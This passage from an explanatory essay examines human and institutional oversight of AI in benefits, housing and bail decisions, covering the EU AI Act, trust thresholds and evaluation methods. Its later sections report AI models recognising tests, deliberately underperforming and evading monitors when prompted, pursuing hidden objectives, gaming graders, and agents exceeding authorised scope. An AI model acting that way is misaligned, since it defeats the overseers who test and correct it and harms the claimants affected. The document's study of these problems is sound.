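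The prospect of blame can also change decisions without improving them. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon after the vote, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

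Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. A refused claimant needs someone who can explain the decision, listen to her and change it. A reviewer who does this could be worth having even if they slightly lower the system's accuracy. But an official who signs 200 refusals a day does not do this, so the argument supports a good appeal process more than routine approval of every decision.

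Reviewing only appeals can also make the condition for accuracy easier to meet. Suppose 1,000 refusals include 100 wrong ones, and 60 of the wrongly refused claimants and 90 of the rightly refused ones appeal. Only 60 percent of the appealed refusals are right, so the reviewer's ratio needs to exceed 1.5 instead of 9. Claimants may also bring new evidence, which should help the reviewer tell wrong refusals from right ones.

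This advantage disappears if too many of the people who appeal had received correct decisions. In the earlier example of school grades, 100 of the 110 pupils who appealed deserved their low grades, so the reviewers would have needed a ratio above 10, but theirs was 4. An appeal process also doesn't help the 40 wrongly refused claimants who never appeal.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show that any planned human oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan. This puts responsibility on the people who can change the system. Claimants need both institutional oversight and a right of appeal, and the two do not conflict.

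### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

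The Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires developers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" that they may over-rely on the system. An on-screen warning might satisfy this wording, but knowing about a bias does not give a reviewer the time or evidence to detect an error. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

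Regulators will also need a way to check whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily show this. An inspector can confirm that a system has an override button without learning whether anyone uses it well. The condition w/r > a/(1 − a) would be a more demanding test for yes-or-no decisions, but Article 14 sets no such threshold.

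The 2026 amendment described earlier postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, is 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the relevant technical standards and guidelines first. An agency that buys a system before these duties apply can still write equivalent ones into its contract.

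### Better uses of reviewers

An agency can learn more from checking a few decisions thoroughly than from glancing at all of them. If it issues 50,000 refusals a year, spending two minutes on each takes about 1,670 hours, while spending an hour on each of 500 randomly chosen refusals takes 500 hours. If 5 percent of refusals are wrong, careful reviewers should find about 25 errors in the sample, perhaps enough to reveal a common cause such as misread self-employment income. The agency can then reopen every refusal with that feature. But random samples often miss rare faults. A fault that affects one refusal in 1,000 would be absent from the sample about 60 percent of the time.

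The agency can also measure its reviewers. Suppose it adds 400 test files to their ordinary work, half with a wrong output and half with a right one. If the reviewers reject 60 of the wrong outputs and 10 of the right ones, w is 30 percent and r is 5 percent. With a system that is 95 percent accurate, requiring reviewers to approve every decision would then do more harm than good if all errors matter equally. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will overstate how well the reviewers catch errors.

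Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky tried a form of escalation in its Administrative Release programme, which automatically released people arrested for certain misdemeanours if they had low risk scores (Albright, 2025). Judges still decided the other cases, so the software could release people but could not jail anyone by itself. A benefits agency could similarly let software approve clear claims and send every possible refusal to an official. Such rules can still treat groups unequally if some groups are less likely to qualify for an automatic decision, as may happen when scores depend on criminal records.

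Agencies can also decide how much discretion to give each reviewer. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled judges and constraining the least skilled. For example, their results support training judges to consider a defendant's financial resources when setting bail. Ranking individual reviewers is riskier, because a reviewer may have made too few overrides to be judged fairly and may be pursuing a legitimate aim that the records do not measure. Ben-Michael and colleagues offer a cautious rule for when a person should defer to the AI. The rule replaces the human decision only in types of case where the data show that the AI would do better even under the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes.

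Reviewers need enough time to read the evidence in each case, access to facts beyond the system's summary, and the power to reject its output without harming their careers. An agency that asks reviewers to justify every override but no approvals gives them a reason to approve. It could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both. Reviewers also need a way to act on repeated errors. If several of them report that the system doesn't account for time spent in hospital, a named official should be able to suspend refusals affected by that error until the agency fixes it.

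## How trust should change as capability grows

The better a system gets, the less a reviewer can add, so it is tempting to conclude that people should simply trust AI more as it improves. The reasoning goes like this:

1. More capable systems make fewer errors.
2. Fewer errors mean a better decision in the case at hand.
3. Better decisions are fairer and serve the public better.
4. People should therefore trust AI systems more as their capability grows.

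None of the premises is simply true, and trust needs more than they supply.

### Fewer errors, but not for everyone

On tasks with checkable answers, newer models make fewer errors on average, but their reliability has improved more slowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks. It measured whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with reworded instructions and failing tools, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Over 24 months of model releases, the combined score for these properties rose only slightly and more slowly than accuracy.

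Their measure of consistent outcomes shows why this matters to claimants. For each task they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two systems that each get 80 percent of claims right can therefore score differently. One that always fails on the same 20 claims in every 100 scores 1, while one with an 80 percent chance of success on every claim scores 0.36. An agency using the consistent system can look for what the 20 claims have in common and send similar ones to an official. With the inconsistent system, a wrongly refused claimant might succeed by applying again the next day, and nobody could predict which claim the system would get wrong next.

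The study covers a short period, so it does not show that reliability will always lag. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also argue for limiting the power of AI systems, so the study is not independent support for that view.

Institutions also tend to give better systems bigger jobs, so the number of mistakes can rise even as the error rate falls. A system that gets 5 percent of 1,000 cases wrong makes 50 mistakes, while a successor that gets 1 percent of 100,000 cases wrong makes 1,000.

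Even when the total number of mistakes falls, some people's chances can get worse. An agency might replace its system and see this change in 10,000 claims, 500 of them from people in unusual circumstances, such as seasonal workers or people raising a relative's child:

| Wrong decisions | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 ordinary claims | 950 (10%) | 190 (2%) |
| 500 unusual claims | 50 (10%) | 150 (30%) |
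| All claims | 1,000 (10%) | 340 (3.4%) |

The agency has cut errors by two-thirds overall, but a seasonal worker's risk of a wrong decision has tripled, so she has reason to rely on the new system less than the old one.

The third premise fails when a system predicts the wrong thing, as the health software described earlier did. Greater accuracy also doesn't give anyone a hearing, an appeal or a say in the rules.

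Trustworthiness requires ability, benevolence and integrity, but greater capability supplies only ability. A more capable version of the agent that closes difficult files to clear a backlog could write a plausible reason for closing each one. Integrity does depend partly on ability. An agency may promise to make exceptions for people in hospital, but a model that cannot recognise a hospital stay in a rambling letter cannot keep that promise. A more capable model could keep it, but its capability does not ensure that it will.

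The argument therefore supports relying more on a system for tasks where someone has checked its results for the kinds of people it affects. Trusting the system more requires separate evidence about its aims.

### How sure an institution has to be

An institution rarely has conclusive evidence of a system's aims, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let q be the probability that the system pursues the purpose people gave it. This is different from accuracy, since a system could be 99 percent accurate at something nobody intended. If the system pursues the right purpose, delegation brings a gain G compared with leaving the decision to people. If it does not, delegation brings a loss L. The expected result is qG − (1 − q)L, which is positive only if:

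q > L/(L + G)

A system that decides small hardship payments might bring a gain of 1 if it has the right purpose and a loss of 9 if it has the wrong one. The agency should then delegate only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the system has the right purpose. For a more capable successor that could run the whole benefits programme, the gain might be 2 and the loss 98, which raises the threshold to 98 percent. An agency that is 95 percent sure of each system should delegate only to the weaker one.

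Greater capability raises the threshold only if the possible loss grows faster than the gain. If the successor had a gain of 6 and a loss of 9, the threshold would fall to 60 percent. This could happen in a narrow job such as reading handwritten medical letters, where a better system helps more people but has few new ways to hurt them.

An agency can also lower the threshold by limiting the loss. It could restrict the system to small sums, keep its decisions reversible and halt it automatically if refusals jump. With a gain of 2, cutting the loss from 98 to 8 would lower the threshold from 98 percent to 80 percent.

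The agency and its claimants may need different thresholds because they face different gains and losses. If the agency would gain 5 when delegation works and lose 5 in compensation and embarrassment when it fails, its threshold is 50 percent. If claimants would gain 1 from faster payments and could lose 9, their threshold is 90 percent. An agency that counts only its own gains and losses will delegate too soon.

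The model is crude because a system may pursue the right purpose in most cases and the wrong one in others. It also treats a 2 percent chance of losing 98 as the same as a guaranteed loss of about 2, but people may reasonably reject even a small chance of a disaster they could not undo.

### What a track record proves

Much of the evidence about a system's purpose comes from its past behaviour. Suppose an agency checks 3,000 independent decisions and finds no serious faults. If the true rate of serious faults were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. The agency can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases approximates this limit.

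A rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 1,000 serious faults in a million decisions. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the agency would need about 300,000 cases with no serious faults. If it found one serious fault among the original 3,000, the limit would rise to about 0.16 percent.

Experience alone can never show that the gravest faults are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Proving that a system meets this target from a clean record would take about three billion flight hours, so the industry also has to analyse in advance how its systems could fail. A record of 3,000 clean benefit decisions is very short by comparison.

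The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If only 30 of the 3,000 claims came from self-employed people, the limit for that group is about 10 percent, and a recession could bring thousands more claims from them. Replacing the model has a similar effect, because a more capable version may not share its predecessor's strengths. Rapid growth in capability therefore makes it harder to build a long record for any one version.

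Cases that look separate may not be independent. If the 3,000 files contain 100 situations repeated 30 times each, and the model always treats the same situation the same way, the agency has effectively checked only 100 cases, and the limit is then about 3 percent.

Checkers can also miss faults. If they notice only half of the serious ones, the limit doubles to 0.2 percent, and if they notice one in ten, it rises to 1 percent. An agency that counts only successful appeals as faults will miss people who were wrongly refused and gave up.

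Testing more cases doesn't help if a system acts differently when it recognises that someone is watching. The models in the hiring audit described earlier could identify some requests as bias tests, although the audit did not establish that they hid a bias. If a system can recognise a test, a clean record is good evidence only of how it behaves in such tests. People can also behave well while the stakes are low. A treasurer, for example, may handle small sums honestly for years and then steal a large one.

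### When nobody knows the right answer

Counting faults requires somebody to recognise them, which may be impossible when a decision has no agreed right answer. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose examining how widely a recommendation holds up instead of whether it is correct. They have a model choose between two options, then test the choice in four ways:

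- They repeat the same question ten times.
- They present the same decision differently, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse instead of which is better.
- They narrow the question, for example from managers to HR managers.
- They extend it to a broader or related group, for example from managers to all employees.

A recommendation is classified as having no warrant if the model's preference changes when the question is repeated or rephrased. If the preference changes only in a narrower case, the recommendation has conditional warrant, and the person using it needs to find out which case applies. It has basic warrant if it fails only when extended, and strong warrant if it passes every test.

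In the housing example, an official could ask a model to choose between Amira, who sleeps in her car, and Chloe, whose family lives in a crowded home. If the model picks Amira but switches when the official lists Chloe first, its recommendation doesn't help the official decide. If it switches only when the official adds that Amira could stay with her sister, the official knows to check whether that is true.

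Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 everyday and professional questions. Among OpenAI's models, recommendations with no warrant fell from 78 for GPT-4.1 nano to 47 for GPT-5.4 mini and 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three. This supports the claim that capability makes recommendations steadier. The result is compatible with the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found, because choosing between two options takes one answer, while an agent's task can take many steps.

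The models' stated confidence could not reliably replace these tests. When the researchers asked whether a musician should prefer filling a 100-seat venue or selling 750 tickets in a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100 percent confidence in choices that they reversed when asked again.

Vardi and Sedoc also used 40 questions for which experts had set or checked the expected level of warrant in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's results matched the expected level 60 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 nano's 30 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So even the best model's results are only a rough guide.

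Testing too few variations can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is, because an untested case might have reversed it. A model with a fixed prejudice could also pass every test. Vardi and Sedoc add that the same result may justify acting when a decision is low-stakes and reversible, but not when it is serious and irreversible. Consistently recommending Amira would not settle whether need should count for more than family size, or give the model authority to decide.

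### Good judgement through training

As AI systems become more capable, one option is to give them more room for judgement, on the view that good judgement tends to come with capability and the right training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines to explain why Anthropic gives its Claude models few strict rules. They describe Claude as highly capable and compare relying on its judgement to the way people "trust experienced senior professionals to exercise judgment based on experience".

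Their other reason is that a model might learn bad values from a rule. If developers trained Claude to always recommend professional help, even when this did not serve the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people. Anthropic's announcement of the document, *Claude's new constitution*, claims that explaining the company's intentions makes training "more likely to cultivate good values".

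This view is most persuasive when rigid rules lead to injustice. The formalist model in the late-appeals example refused all five people who had been in hospital. A model that understood the purpose of the exception could have accepted all five without anyone having to list every good excuse in advance.

The comparison with professionals leaves out much of what makes them trustworthy. A senior surgeon has passed exams and worked for years under supervision, and she can lose her licence. A new model has no comparable career or licence. Capability can also serve bad purposes, so the case for trusting a more capable model depends mostly on how it was trained.

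Askell and colleagues do not claim that capability alone is enough for trust. They call AI training "still far from perfect" and warn that a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. Because of this risk, they currently want Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical principles.

### Autonomy in steps

Later in the same document, Anthropic proposes a system of checks "in which AI agency is incrementally expanded the more trust is established". Evidence for that trust would come from "direct checks or their track record or both", and how much autonomy an AI gets would depend on the situation and the level of risk.

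The company's argument compares four possibilities, because a model may have good or bad values and may accept or resist human correction:

| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose a little value | People may avoid catastrophe, but by luck |
| Bad values | People can avert a disaster | Catastrophe is possible |

People cannot yet verify whether a model's values are good, so Anthropic concludes that the model should accept correction. This argument is strong if the people correcting the model are trustworthy. Anthropic concedes that a model that always submits to its developer is dangerous if the developer's interests are not good for humanity. It also admits that if its model, Claude, has good values, the company may be imposing restrictions it would regret if it could verify those values.

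Delegating in steps can be worthwhile for an agency even when delegating everything at once is not. If the agency is only 85 percent sure of the purpose of the system with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, delegating every case has an expected value of −0.5, while delegating 1 percent of cases has an expected value of −0.005. If this trial reveals the system's purpose, the agency can delegate the other 99 percent only if the purpose is right. The whole plan has an expected value of about +0.84.

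The plan fails if a system with the wrong purpose behaves well during the trial. The agency then learns nothing and delegates the remaining cases anyway, for an expected value of about −0.49. The case for extending autonomy in steps therefore depends on evidence that such a system could not fake.

The track record should also limit how many more decisions the system is given at each step. If 3,000 cases without a serious fault put the upper limit on the fault rate at 0.1 percent, the next 10,000 decisions might include about ten serious faults. The agency should go ahead only if it could find and repair that many. It also has to be able to withdraw the system if results worsen, which it can't do if it has dismissed its caseworkers after one good year.

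Someone has to decide when to give a system more autonomy. Anthropic gives its own official processes the final say when people who direct Claude disagree about safety, but a public agency should not let a supplier decide how much power its product gets over claimants.

### Withholding power

Others would limit what AI systems can do instead of waiting for proof that their values are good. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They say people who focus on superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep highly capable systems from gaining power, and so try to align systems that are already powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own view as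 "precisely the opposite", since they think people can keep highly capable systems from gaining power.

They prefer audits, monitoring, reversible actions and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit to having a person approve every decision. If a person had to approve everything, they expect that the person would start to approve decisions without checking them, or that a less safe competitor would win. They also recommend "least privilege", a security principle that gives a system access only to what its task requires. A system that decides hardship payments, for example, could not alter tax records or its own refusal rules, even after ten faultless years. These measures reduce L in the threshold, so the agency needs less confidence in the system's purpose.

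Two other researchers see more danger in AI that acts on its own. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute warns that increasingly autonomous AI will "more and more absorb power" instead of granting it to people (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions with estimates of its uncertainty, but would not pursue goals in the world. A benefits agency could ask such a system how likely a claimant was to be eligible and leave the decision to an official. But if the official always followed the answer, the system would in practice have much of the power its designers meant to withhold.

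*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but grants that their policy conclusions may still be correct. The disagreement matters because access limits and circuit breakers work only if a system cannot get around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in control depends partly on their prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, a system without direct access to the tax records might talk an official into changing them. The persuasion experiments described earlier give some reason for concern, although a participant risks much less by changing a political opinion than an official does by breaking the rules at work.

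Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to do the most to keep people in control of AI, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". This argument is less convincing for public decisions, because benefit claimants cannot switch agencies the way dissatisfied customers can switch companies. Robodebt continued for years despite its errors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation should help, and public agencies would need it most.

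### The cost of waiting

If an institution doesn't let AI make a decision, people will keep making it, with all their present flaws. Human officials ruined innocent parents in the Netherlands, and most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Askell and colleagues argue that for Anthropic, unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe. The company profits when people use Claude, but the point also applies to a public agency that sells nothing.

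Suppose an agency's officials wrongly refuse 3,000 eligible people a year. A system with the right purpose would wrongly refuse 1,000, so each year of delay would deny 2,000 people money they are owed. A system with the wrong purpose would wrongly refuse 23,000 people before anyone stopped it, 20,000 more than the officials. Waiting for a year is therefore expected to do less harm unless the agency is more than 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent, sure that the system has the right purpose. An agency that is 85 percent sure should wait, while one that is 95 percent sure can expect to do more harm by waiting.

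Worse officials would lower the threshold. If they wrongly refused 5,000 people a year, the gain would be 4,000 and the loss 18,000, for a threshold of about 82 percent. Faster detection would also lower it. With the original officials, and monitoring that limited the extra wrongful refusals to 5,000, the threshold would be about 71 percent. An agency worried about delay can therefore improve its monitoring instead of accepting more risk.

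Waiting is most useful if it produces evidence. For a year, the agency could run the system alongside its officials without acting on the system's decisions, and have independent reviewers examine the cases where the system and the officials disagree. If the agency just postpones the choice, it will have the same doubts a year later, and another 2,000 people will have gone without money they are owed.

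The agency could also give officials the system's advice in the meantime. This might prevent some of the 2,000 wrongful refusals, but probably not all, because people often overrule good advice.

People harmed by a delay in adopting an AI system are easy to overlook. A machine that wrongly refuses thousands of people may cause a scandal, but an official's wrongful refusal looks like an ordinary case. The claimant may never learn that a system the agency had already tested would have approved her. Delay and a faulty system could both harm claimants, so the agency should ask them how long to wait before using the system.

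## Testing whether a system deserves trust

Evaluators can test how a system behaves, monitor it in use, read the reasoning it writes out and examine its internal computation. Each method can miss faults that another would find. Who does the testing also matters, because the companies that sell AI systems still do much of it themselves.

### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, an evaluator gives a system questions or scenarios and examines its responses. The twin tests described earlier are one example. A failed test reveals a fault, but a system that passes may still have faults in situations nobody thought to test.

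In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results hold outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results get less accurate as evaluators move from a model to the system built around it, and then to several agents working together. For example, a model that reads housing files well on its own may make mistakes once a city connects it to a database with outdated addresses.

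OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained for long tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. The new tests should catch the same failures again, but they don't measure how many others remain.

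Tests are also less useful if the developer has seen them, because the developer can then train a model to pass them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work on confidential testing, including a post in which Google DeepMind researchers write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A city could likewise keep its test files hidden from its AI supplier.

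### When a system recognises a test

Secrecy doesn't help if the system can tell that a file is a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut the rate of secret rule-breaking in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and in one experimental training run the rate of this awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers found that the awareness made secret rule-breaking less common, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

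A clean test result can be much weaker evidence that a system is sound if the system recognises the test. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a system has a serious hidden fault. It runs a test that would expose such a fault 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance of a fault to (0.05 × 0.1)/(0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.5 percent. If the system recognises the test, so that the test would expose the fault only 20 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4 percent.

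An agency can partly avoid this problem by checking real decisions, picked at random after the system has made them. The file then contains no sign of whether a decision will be checked. If the system behaved well everywhere because any decision might be checked, it would still be treating claimants properly. But random samples can miss rare faults.

### Monitoring and written reasoning

Monitoring means checking what a system does while it works, often with another AI system. It covers situations no tester imagined, but it may detect a wrongful refusal only after the applicant has lost a home. The monitor can also fail. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review in the summer of 2026 and had not verified the company's fixes.

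Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The experiments with hints showed that this reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. It can still be useful for safety if a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing down the steps. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo notes.

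OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, gave some support to that warning. It reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests undetected, and it sometimes escaped notice in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

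Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are much stronger evidence of what it can do than of what it tends to do. They still make a chain of thought with no signs of misbehavior less reassuring than it was with earlier models.

Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which reuses the same layers so that more of the computation can happen without appearing as text. Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts worried more about the precedent. They fear that other companies will take the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

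### Examining a model's internal workings

Researchers can also study the numbers inside a model as it processes a file. They look for a pattern that corresponds to a trait such as an applicant's race, alter the pattern and see whether the decision changes. Karvonen and Marks did this in the hiring study described earlier, in which the models' written reasoning gave no sign of bias. Neutralising the patterns for race and gender reduced the bias to under 2.5 percent in every case, and usually to under 1 percent.

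Faults are harder to find when nobody knows what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data all succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The successful teams also learned a lot from the training data, so the experiment is better evidence for giving auditors deep access than for any single technique. Researchers still cannot interpret most of what happens inside a large model, and a search that finds no bad objective does not prove that none exists.

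### From technical agents to housing claims

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what people had authorised, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems during tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These agents were working on technical tasks, using tools and taking many steps that could go wrong. A model that reads one housing file and returns a decision has far fewer ways to exceed its authority. It is more likely to misread a medical letter, apply a rule too harshly or favour one group, and the incidents provide almost no evidence of how often models make these mistakes.

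They are more relevant to an agent that runs the whole housing list and can search records, email landlords and close files. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for. An agent rewarded for closing housing cases quickly might then close the difficult files, like the backlog agent described earlier.

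Good results from technical tasks transfer no better. An agent that never touches a forbidden server may still decide housing claims unfairly.

### Encouraging results and who produced them

OpenAI's measurements indicate that Astra is better aligned than Sol, even though Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at resisting instructions hidden in the material it reads. This matters for public decisions because an applicant could hide such an instruction in an uploaded letter.

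The two findings about Astra may be connected. Suppose Sol misbehaves seriously 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases, while Astra misbehaves 60 times and the monitor catches 40. Flags would fall by half even though misbehaviour fell by only 40 percent. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, some of the reported improvement could come from missed cases. Astra also kept within its authorised scope better in OpenAI's other tests, so missed cases are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

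In its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic assesses the risk from misalignment as low. In August 2026, it reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. The study is good evidence that developers can reduce failures they have identified and that AI can help them do it, but it doesn't show how many failures remain undiscovered.

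AI companies know their own models best, but they profit if the models look safe. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a partial remedy by testing each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. Praise from a competitor is more credible than praise from the developer. Still, both companies gain if the public trusts AI in general, so rivals cannot replace evaluators with no financial stake in AI.

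### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. The use has to be specific, because a model that is safe for summarising housing files may be unsafe for deciding housing cases. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write safety cases.

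OpenAI says that its new outside assessments will complement its own safety cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo Research will assess about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' controls:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
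- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Setting out the claims makes it easier to see which depend on others. If monitors could not detect subversion, a record with no detected attempts would prove little. OpenAI's findings about Astra's reasoning therefore weaken the claim about internal use as well as the one about detection.

Doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims and her doubts are unrelated, she should be only about 81 percent sure that all of them are true. The agency in the earlier hardship example needed to be more than 90 percent sure before delegating, so 81 percent would not be enough.

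Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system approved and may leave out awkward evidence. An agency could give a separate team the same material and pay it to write the strongest case against approval.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research will look for subversion. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will judge the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

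Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how a redaction affects its conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood, in their summer pilot, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The new terms are an improvement because they let readers see where evidence is missing, even if readers can't see the evidence itself.

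The assessors still lack employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that they cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

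Even with good access, outsiders may not have enough time. The Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the researchers who investigated the most serious of the summer's incidents spent six days on site. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but this criticism rests on the researchers' own report.

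Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, one of its business partners, as its first embedded evaluator, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right, because Accenture could lose its other business with Anthropic, as well as the evaluation contract, if it published a damaging report. If it published a favourable one, readers could not tell whether that risk had influenced it.

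### How binding the rules are

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team that checks those safeguards, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose both, and breaking the promise carries no legal penalty. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities.

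Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires outside audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement begins in January 2028 and applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the governor signed it, forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from tying the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

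These guarantees of independence are stronger than the accord's, but the audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework. A company with an undemanding framework might pass easily. The law is also about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that wrongly refused housing to 5,000 families would probably fall outside that definition. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

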